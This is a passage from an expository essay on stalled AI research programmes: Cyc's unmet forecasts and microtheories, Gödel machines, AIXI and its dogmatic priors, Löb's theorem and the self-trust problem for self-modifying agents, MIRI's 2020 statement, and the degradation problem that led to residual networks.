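|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A large knowledge base in about ten years, with many expert systems connecting to it in the mid to late 1990s | About a million assertions by 1995, but Cyc never became a standard base for other programs |
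| 1990 | The project might conclude within five years | It continued, from 1995 at a private company, Cycorp |
| 1991 | Ten million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would add knowledge more easily by reading | About a million assertions in 1995, written by hand |
| 1995 | Very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, a system that turned English into Cyc's language was right about half the time |
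| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 and all human knowledge by 2011, followed by original experiments | About 30 million assertions by 2022, and no experiments |
| 2015 | The pump is 95% primed, at 15 million assertions | In 2023 people still checked every axiom by hand |

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also grew. Lenat's original figure was a million axioms. In 1991 it was ten million facts, and in 2001 he was aiming for 100 million, which he thought was about what a typical person knows. These figures don't all describe exactly the same milestone, but forecasters can learn very little from a target that rises tenfold whenever the project approaches it.

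In 1995 Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success". He had foreseen that it might fail, but his theory did not allow for what happened. The team wrote its million axioms roughly on schedule, and the expected learning did not follow.

### Contradictions and microtheories

At first, Lenat's team removed as much context as they could from each assertion and put all the assertions in one pool. But few common-sense statements are true in every context. One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery. Each new assertion rested on unstated assumptions that could conflict with those behind the others.

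The team also gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. The scheme became unmanageable because dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced it with assertions that hold by default, as in nonmonotonic logic, and with statements such as "A is less likely than B". The program then compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

To deal with the clashing assumptions, they divided the pool into microtheories, sets of assertions that only have to be consistent within themselves. Lenat gave the example of noses in total darkness. Suppose Ann is facing Bob, and let p be the statement "Ann can see Bob's nose". The pool contains two relevant assertions:

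- You can see the nose of a person who is facing you.
- You cannot see anything.

The first assertion implies p, and the second, which someone wrote with darkness in mind, implies not p. In classical logic, any statement follows from this contradiction. If both assertions hold only by default, the program has one argument for p and one against it, and no reason to prefer either.

Cyc's language has a relation for truth in a context, where ist(c, p) means that p is true in microtheory c. With one microtheory for daylight and one for darkness, the two conclusions become:

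- ist(Daylight, p)
- ist(Darkness, not p)

These are compatible, because a contradiction would require p and not p in the same microtheory. The program can still move an assertion from one microtheory to another if it also brings any assumptions the two do not share. Daylight assumes that there is enough light, so p enters Darkness as "if there is enough light, Ann can see Bob's nose". This is true in Darkness, but it doesn't imply p there because there is no light.

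Microtheories largely answer Birnbaum's objection that one contradictory entry makes a large database meaningless. A contradiction now damages only the microtheory that contains it and any others that inherit that microtheory's assertions. By 1991 Lenat no longer considered global consistency necessary and thought it was probably impossible for a knowledge base of this size.

A drawback of microtheories is that the program must determine which one applies before it can answer a question. Suppose a user explains that Ann and Bob are in a cinema when the power fails, and asks whether Ann can see Bob's nose. The microtheory for darkness seems to apply, unless the emergency lights come on or Bob is looking at his phone. To choose correctly, the program needs information about cinemas, power cuts and phones, which is the kind of common sense that Cyc was supposed to provide. Lenat and Marcus (2023),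 in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, list reasoning about contexts among the abilities that a trustworthy AI must have, and note that people usually leave part of the context unsaid.

The same difficulty arises whenever someone adds an assertion, because they must choose a microtheory for it. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep, and researchers who studied a version of it found that even a trained specialist could easily take several minutes to choose the right one. A machine that learned by reading would have to make this choice for every new fact, without help. Dividing the knowledge base into microtheories removed the contradictions but probably made it harder for Cyc to learn by itself.

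### Thirty million assertions

By 1995 the project had used about 100 person-years to write a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. Liu puts the totals by 2022 at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is roughly 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 afterwards. If the early assertions had made later ones much faster to add, the second figure should have been many times the first. Liu estimates that the cost of a new assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but suspects that the later ones, often for a particular client's business, were simply easier to write.

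Cycorp survived these problems. About half its money came from the US military and intelligence agencies until around 2010, and from 2016 it relied on commercial work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat considered the system ready for use. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, and Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with widely used techniques for handling context and large-scale reasoning. Cyc stalled in its main goal but its owner stayed profitable, whereas the sponsors in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams have to abandon their projects.

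### Why Cyc never learned by itself

Lenat's theory predicts self-sustained learning only above some threshold of knowledge, which suggests that Cyc had too little. Cyc's thirtyfold growth since 1995 counts against this explanation but cannot refute it, because nobody knew where the threshold was. Lenat's later estimate is stronger evidence against it. If 15 million assertions were 95% of what Cyc needed in 2015, the 25 million it had by 2021 were about 1.6 times what it needed.

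Logic may also be the wrong form for common sense. The team had already replaced its original language around 1990 because that language, built from objects with lists of properties, was awkward for statements about what people believe or want. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but called writing it in logic a classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. Liu suspects that much of what ordinary sentences mean cannot be expressed in such a language at all. Liu searched the literature for examples of Cyc translating English into its own language and found only four, all easy. The lack of harder examples gives this suspicion some support, although the company was secretive and may have had better ones.

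Language models provide stronger evidence. In 1995 Lenat argued that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but models trained to predict text now do this easily. Their success shows that a machine can acquire a good deal of common sense without hand-written axioms, though it does not rule out that a machine with such axioms could have started to learn.

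Slow inference was a problem for Cyc. Lenat and Marcus explain that if a logical language can express anything people can say in English, a general reasoning program for it runs much too slowly. Cycorp therefore wrote specialised programs for particular kinds of problem. It had two in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. Cyc ran faster without the general program, so Cycorp switched it off in 2010. Lenat and Marcus consider the problem solved, since Cyc can reason in real time. But when Cyc took too long over a new kind of problem, the staff would ask a human expert for shortcuts and add them to the system. A machine that learned new subjects by itself would have had to find such shortcuts without that help.

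Liu also blames secrecy. Cycorp never released the full system, took most of its documentation offline around 2015, and published no results on public benchmarks. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that an outsider could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished. Outside criticism might have exposed faults earlier, but secrecy better explains why we know so little about the failure than why Cyc failed. Cycorp did offer a small public version from 2001 to 2017 and a larger one to researchers, and neither attracted much use. Even Cycorp's staff, who had the whole system, did not get it to learn.

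The most pessimistic explanation is that the goal was impossible. Liu comes close to this view by pointing out a conflict in Lenat's views. Lenat held that translating English into Cyc's language takes common sense, and that neural networks cannot acquire common sense from scratch. If so, neural networks should be bad at the translation. Yet by 2023 he and Marcus rated language models as often better than Cyc at understanding English, and hoped that they could do the translating. The conflict is real, but it could be resolved by having a network propose translations, even if they are often wrong, and having Cyc reject the ones that make no sense. Cycorp and others tried versions of this in the 2000s, with some success. Nobody has proved that a store of logical assertions cannot learn by itself, and the failure of one project is weak evidence for such a general claim.

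No published test separates these explanations, and more than one may be true. A useful test would run the same learning program with stores of one, ten and thirty million assertions, have it read the same texts each time, and count how many correct assertions it added per hour of human help. The count should rise steeply with the size of the store if Cyc only lacked knowledge, and stay roughly flat if logic was the wrong form for that knowledge. Repeating the test with more computing time would show how much slow inference mattered.

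### Combining Cyc with language models

Lenat died in 2023, shortly after he and Marcus published their case for combining Cyc's approach with language models. Their paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining each step of its reasoning, giving the source of each fact, and withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives. They argued that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. In their example, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. A system like Cyc can show the full chain of deductions behind an answer, so people can check it.

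Mistakes like the one about Romeo are weak evidence against current models, which have improved greatly since 2023. The argument about checking is more durable. Mathematicians already do something similar when they use a formal proof checker to verify a proof written by a language model. But a proof checker works from a small set of exact rules, whereas Cyc's axioms have exceptions and depend on context. A language model that used Cyc as a checker would still need to choose the right microtheory, and Cyc might not catch a wrong choice.

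Some researchers still want something like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, general-purpose store of knowledge persists in AI. The paper's 32 authors include Vladimir Lifschitz, whose causal axioms solved the Yale shooting problem almost 40 years earlier.

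## Self-trust and the theory of ideal agents

Lenat tried to reach a self-improving machine by building one. Around 2000, two researchers at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA instead defined perfect machines mathematically and left building them for later. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Marcus Hutter defined an agent that was supposed to make the best possible decisions in any world a computer could simulate. Their definitions were precise enough for other people to prove theorems about them, and some of the theorems revealed problems. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, and Hutter's agent can perform terribly if its designer makes an unlucky choice at the start.

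### Gödel machines and AIXI

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the computer's hardware, the program's own code, the environment, and a utility function that scores expected future success and takes computing time into account. When the search finds new code and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine switches. The new code may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

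The proof has to show that the new code is better than keeping the current program, which could search further and find something better later. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources. He acknowledged that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. But he wrote that this "should not worry us", since without a proof humans could not do much either.

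Hutter's agent is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, offered as a mathematical definition of the AI problem. He observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what driving well means. In his framework an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. AIXI does not know the rules of its environment, so it considers every environment that a program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits starts with about one in a million. The value of a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, is then

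V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V_ν(π),

where the sum runs over all environments ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V_ν(π) is the reward that π can expect in ν. AIXI is the policy with the highest value. As it acts, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted its observations well.

Hutter called the theory parameter-free and argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate all the weights. He designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, and even for 100-bit programs the factor 2^l exceeds 10³⁰.

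### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine reasons in a formal theory, a set of axioms with exact rules of proof. Let T be such a theory, and suppose it includes ordinary arithmetic. Because numbers can encode proofs, some of the statements in T's own language are about what T can prove. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that:

If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

Anyone who trusts T accepts the statement in quotation marks for every P. But T itself can prove it only for those P that it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

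1. Suppose T proves "if P is provable in T, then P".
2. Add "not P" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory proves that P is not provable in T, because otherwise P would be true.
3. Adding "not P" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves P. In step 2, the enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. So T proves P.

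### An agent that cannot trust its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to self-improving AI in a 2013 draft about "tiling" agents, which build successors of their own design, much as identical tiles cover a floor. They named the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave a compact version of it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

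Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent should never do worse than its default.

Now suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a faster successor of the same design, which also reasons in T. The agent has to prove that nothing the successor does will be worse than the default. It can try to argue as follows:

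1. According to the successor's code, it will take either the default or an action b that comes with a valid proof in T that b is at least as good.
2. If the successor takes the default, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes b, then "b is at least as good as the default" is provable in T.
4. Whatever is provable in T is true, so b is at least as good as the default.

The argument fails at step 4, which the agent needs for every possible action b because it does not know which one the successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, T can justify this step only for actions that T already proves to be at least as good as the default. The agent would have to prove in advance that no possible action is worse than the default of doing nothing, but some actions are worse. It therefore rejects the successor, even though the successor is as safe as the agent itself.

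Adding step 4 to T as an axiom makes matters worse. If P is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T never proves a contradiction. A theory that proves this about itself is inconsistent and can prove anything, so the agent would approve every suggestion, however bad.

The obstacle disappears if the successor reasons in a weaker theory. Let T0 be standard set theory, let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, because T7 contains step 4 for T6. That successor can approve one that reasons in T5. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T0 and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way. Starting from T1000 only delays this. The successors may be faster and better informed, but each can prove less than its predecessor.

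Fallenstein and Soares found that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines, and that these machines have a further problem. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving its program alone, but it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything and might happen to choose the best possible action. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

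Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, but it concerns only the rewrites that the machine makes, and the machine may make hardly any. He had foreseen that a machine might never prove an improvement, but he illustrated this with "pathological examples" of environments and utility functions. Fallenstein and Soares found the same failure in an ordinary case, where a machine replaces itself with a slightly better version. His remark about humans is also unconvincing, since programmers routinely replace software after testing it, and mathematicians use set theory without a proof that it is consistent. Löb's theorem was already 48 years old when Schmidhuber published the design, so the evidence needed to predict the obstacle was available.

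### The procrastination paradox

One attempted solution uses an infinite series of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound, meaning that the next proves only true statements. The chain of successors can then continue indefinitely without any theory having to prove its own soundness.

Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

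Yudkowsky (2013) reported a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains the mistake. If each theory in such a series proves that the next is sound, the axioms can be true only of nonstandard number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement "someone presses the button at some time" can then be true because the press happens at one of these extra times, which never arrives.

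An agent that reasons in standard set theory avoids the paradox because it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects the agent here, and that a way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A commenter in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that the paradox is a real problem. In a finite universe there is a last agent, which has to press the button itself because it has no successor. The paradox also disappears if every delay leaves the agent slightly worse off, since pressing now is then better than waiting. These are good answers to the button example, but they do not remove the Löbian obstacle, which arises as soon as an agent considers a single successor.

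Fallenstein found a partial solution by limiting what each agent trusts its successor about. There is an infinite series of sound theories in which each one proves that the next is right about statements of the form "for every time t, some checkable fact holds up to t". The checkable fact could be that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite period of waiting can refute it. An agent can therefore trust an endless line of successors to keep avoiding a disaster, but not to do something eventually. An agent that values rewards less the later they come can also put comparisons of total reward into the permitted form, because rewards after a distant enough date hardly matter.

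Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, restored trust differently, by letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it could not change some parts of its own code. It would then lose the complete freedom to rewrite itself that was the main attraction of a Gödel machine.

### Does the obstacle depend on formal proof?

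Real agents rarely prove anything about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also objects that an agent has to assume how likely various observations are and how reliable its memory is, so the agent's proofs about the environment are no more trustworthy than statistics. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but consider it a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code. This division is reasonable, although even a proof about code assumes that the computer stores and runs the code correctly.

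Other critics observe that people predict their own behaviour fairly well, and that programmers prove useful facts about particular programs even though no general method works for all programs. Defenders reply that an AI might modify itself a billion times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, we should expect a thousand corruptions, so ordinary confidence would not be enough. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing catches and reverses a bad change before the next one.

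The problem extends somewhat beyond formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. Besides such sentences, Löb's theorem needs only three assumptions: an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, knows that it knows each thing it knows, and knows every theorem of its logic. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency. Fallenstein and Soares also mention a system by Paul Christiano and others that assigned probabilities to statements instead of proving them. It avoided the Löbian obstacle but was still subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

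An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect better results on average with a successor than without it, which is easier than proving that every action of the successor will be good. Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block this kind of reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first basic results of this sort, for several versions of a decision theory in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance. These agents give up certainty, since a successor that looks good on average can still do something disastrous.

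### AIXI and its arbitrary prior

AIXI's difficulties come instead from its prior, the starting weight it gives each environment. This weight depends on the length of the shortest program for the environment, which depends on the programming language. In the formal theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, because one machine can simulate another with a translation program of fixed length. For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, since it adds at most a constant number of errors.

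Researchers hoped that something similar would be true of AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is not. Unlike a predictor, which receives the same data whatever it predicts, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the prior discourages an action strongly enough, the agent never tries it and never learns that the prior was wrong.

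Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can lock AIXI into almost any fixed behaviour, such as sitting still. Most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent sits still but gives it zero reward forever once it moves. The rest goes to AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter write the new mixture as

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ν is the punishing environment, ξ is the ordinary mixture, and ε is a small number chosen by the designer. Rewards run from 0 to 1. After any period of sitting still, the agent believes in ν with probability 1/(1 + ε) and in ξ with probability ε/(1 + ε).

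Let ε be 0.1, and suppose that the ordinary mixture predicts an average reward of 0.2 for sitting still. The agent is then 10/11 sure that moving means zero reward forever. Even if moving otherwise brought the maximum reward of 1, its expected reward would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. This is less than 0.2, so the agent sits still. Both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that does not move, so sitting still never changes their probabilities. The agent moves only if its expected reward for sitting still falls to about 0.1 or less.

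The same construction can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Another prior, for agents with a finite lifetime, scrambles the agent's actions so that all policies have the same value. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

These results undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal in an objective sense:

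| Sense of "optimal" | Problem |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimal: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Every policy is Pareto optimal |
| Highest score on the Legg-Hutter measure, the average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity | The score depends on the universal machine, and on some machines doing nothing comes close to the maximum |
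| Performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment | No agent can achieve this |
| The same, but only on average over time | AIXI does not achieve this, though agents that explore more can |

The first result is the most surprising, since Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. His proof was correct, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the same sense, so the property doesn't show that AIXI is better than any other policy. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment in which, once the two first act differently, the policy gets high rewards forever and the rival gets low ones. No rival can therefore do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

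One objection is that no sensible designer would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and a reference machine. That would not help much, because for ε = 0.1 the dogmatic machine can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with only four extra bits. It would also leave the choice of reference machine open.

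AIXI still gets the highest expected reward under its own prior, by definition. But Hutter's description of the theory as having no adjustable parameters no longer holds, because the universal machine is one. Laurent Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in all computable environments, so the 2015 results extended a known weakness. To his credit, Hutter helped refute the strongest claims for his own theory.

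### Partial repairs

An agent can overcome a dogmatic prior by exploring more. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds deliberate experiments to AIXI's ordinary behaviour, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to sharply reduce its rewards. It can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap where rewards are low forever, because the best possible performance there is easy to match. The guarantee therefore wouldn't protect an expensive robot from damage.

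Another shortcoming is that AIXI is not part of its environment. Hutter's model gives the agent and the environment separate memories, and neither can access the other's. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list reflective oracles and logical induction among the frameworks that AIXI's limitations have motivated.

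Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Such an oracle answers whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids a contradiction by randomly answering yes half the time and no half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the borderline case in which the rules allow a random answer. With a shared oracle, ideal agents can reason about themselves and each other as parts of one world, but no computer can fully implement the oracle.

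Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that uses the algorithm comes to trust its own future beliefs, meaning that if it learns it will later consider a statement probable, it considers the statement probable now. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the reasoner never asserts that whatever it believes is true. A computer can run the algorithm, but far too slowly to be useful, and its guarantees cover only the long run, so they can't be used to predict how soon the beliefs become reliable.

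Hutter's AIXI treats the agent as separate from its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends AIXI to agents that are part of the world they model. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and can consider environments that contain other universal agents. They are still ideals that no computer can run. The choice of prior also remains a problem for AIXI. The paper suggests adding exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

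In their 2026 survey, Genewein and colleagues propose using data to choose the prior. Developers would collect as much data as they can from sources that matter to people and train a large network on it to approximate an ideal predictor. This is much more practical than looking for a natural universal machine, but it replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a debatable choice of data, and the resulting prior can no longer be called universal.

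### MIRI's 2020 statement

Much of the work on self-trust came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and Garrabrant did research. In 2017 MIRI began a mostly unpublished set of projects. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), one aim was to find practical foundations for AI that people could align with their goals, without relying on the usual method of training neural networks by gradient descent. Soares, by then the executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

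Soares did not know why, but he named three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. He also said the work was too slow to continue, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. His statement concerns the projects of 2017 rather than the earlier work on self-trust, and it does not mention Löb's theorem. MIRI continued to publish theory, including infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

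This is therefore poor evidence that an internal contradiction stopped a research programme. It is closer to an unexplained failure, in which the people in charge could not tell whether the theory or their own work was at fault. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because most of the research is secret. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the project.

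### AI built without the theory

The companies that hope to build AGI do not use Gödel machines or AIXI. They train large neural networks, test the results and keep what works, so a theorem about agents that act only on proofs gives them no reason to stop. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Orseau, write that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by" the theory of universal AI. Language models improved enormously while the contradictions in that theory slowed the theorists.

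This reply is convincing about the past, because a contradiction in a theory can stall only the research that depends on it, and mainstream AI research did not depend on this one. The theory has since become more relevant as an explanation. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing pretraining as a limited approximation of the ideal predictor inside AIXI, and they cite work showing that prediction could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They think this gives some support to the hope that current methods can go much further, but they stress that the arguments are incomplete. None of this requires a language model to prove that its successor is trustworthy.

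The reply is weaker for anyone who wants a guarantee of safety, which was why MIRI studied self-trust. Testing can show that a new system behaved well in the tests, but not that it and all its successors will behave well afterwards. Fallenstein and Soares described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem in 2014, and Demski and colleagues were still offering sketches in 2025. A developer who required proof of safety before building a more capable system would still be waiting, but the leading developers have not required it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell engineers how to build a combustion engine, and think someone may build superintelligence before the theory is complete.

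## Deep networks that got worse as layers were added, 2015

Developers who develop neural networks by trial and error can run into failures they don't understand. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft found that adding layers to an image-recognition network made it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. They couldn't say why, but their paper offered a simple remedy, which later became a standard part of large language models. Researchers have since proposed several explanations and were still redesigning the remedy in 2026.

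### How error signals travel backwards

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights. The network makes a prediction, and a formula gives it a score, called the loss, for how wrong it is. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the whole process repeats many thousands of times.

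Backpropagation carries the error signal from the last layer to the first. At each layer it multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on the layer's weights and the slope of its function. Many early networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. Unless large weights compensate, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per layer, so after 30 layers at most 0.25³⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, of it is left. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar result for an actual 30-layer sigmoid network, whose gradient at the first layer was 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times the gradient at the last. The early layers of such a network learn practically nothing. If the factors are larger than 1, the signal explodes instead.

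Sepp Hochreiter identified this vanishing gradient problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's history of the field, credits the thesis with finding a major reason deep networks had been so hard to train. According to Andreas Maier in *Five Months in Munich*, Hochreiter also had a remedy, which was to feed a neuron's output back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 so that the signal neither shrank nor grew.

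By 2015 researchers had largely solved the problem in two other ways. They chose random starting weights that kept signals roughly the same size from layer to layer, and they used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network during training. Many had also replaced the sigmoid with the rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

### The degradation problem

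In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues used all of these methods to train networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. A 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one on the 10,000 test pictures, and also on the 50,000 training pictures. A 110-layer network had an error rate above 60%. Two slightly earlier papers had reported the same effect, which He and colleagues called the degradation problem.

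Adding layers raised the training error, so overfitting, the usual explanation when a larger network does worse, doesn't account for the result. An overfitted network has a low training error and a high test error, because it has fitted peculiarities of its training data that don't apply to new data.

The result was baffling because a 56-layer network can match the 20-layer one if its first 20 layers are copied from the trained network and the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. A rectifier layer can do this if each neuron has a weight of 1 from its counterpart in the previous layer and 0 from all the others, since rectifiers don't alter positive numbers. The combined network makes the same predictions as the shallow one, so the best 56-layer network can't have a higher training error than the best 20-layer network. The training algorithm therefore failed to find weights that would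 have performed at least as well as the shallow network's.

Kaiming He and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. They trained networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without shortcut connections, their remedy. The table gives the percentage of validation pictures for which each network's first choice was wrong.

| Layers | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
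|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without shortcuts, the extra 16 layers raised the error by 0.6 percentage points, and the deeper network also had higher training error throughout. With shortcuts, the same layers lowered the error by almost 3 points. At 18 layers, the shortcuts hardly affected the final result, though they sped up early training.

The obvious explanation was vanishing gradients, which He and colleagues considered unlikely because batch normalisation kept the forward signals from dying out and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. Training for three times as long didn't remove the problem. They guessed that deep networks without shortcuts might improve exponentially slowly, and left the cause to future study. This was an unexplained failure by the definition used for AGI research above.

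### Why shortcuts help

A shortcut connection carries the input of a small block of layers, usually two or three, around the block and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input, F(x) is what its layers compute, and y is what the next block receives. The layers only have to learn the residual, which is the difference between the desired output and the input. A plain block needs precise weights to pass a signal through unchanged, while a block with a shortcut only needs F(x) to be zero, which it is if all the weights are zero. He and colleagues thought the ideal output was often close to the input, though probably not identical to it, so small corrections would be easier to learn than a whole new function. Their measurements fit this idea, since layers in networks with shortcuts had smaller outputs than layers in plain ones.

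Shortcuts also help the error signal. If a is the slope of F in one block and b the slope in the next, backpropagation through both multiplies the signal by

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

When a and b are small, the 1 keeps the factor close to 1. Without shortcuts, the factor would be only ab, which is tiny. In the textbook's 30-layer example, adding shortcuts raised the ratio of the first layer's gradient to the last layer's from 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to about 1.

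Shortcuts need no extra weights and almost no extra computing. Kaiming He and his colleagues used them to train a 152-layer network, and a combination of six such networks of different depths won the 2015 ImageNet competition. They also trained a 1,202-layer network to a training error below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network, and this time they blamed overfitting.

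Degradation therefore delayed deeper networks by months at most. The remedy was also less surprising than the problem. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues had published highway networks earlier in 2015, in which learned gates control how much of the input bypasses each layer, and Hochreiter's self-connection used a similar principle. Schmidhuber (2025) traces this history in *Who invented deep residual learning?* and notes that a paper on residual learning has become the most cited scientific article of the century.

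### Shattered gradients

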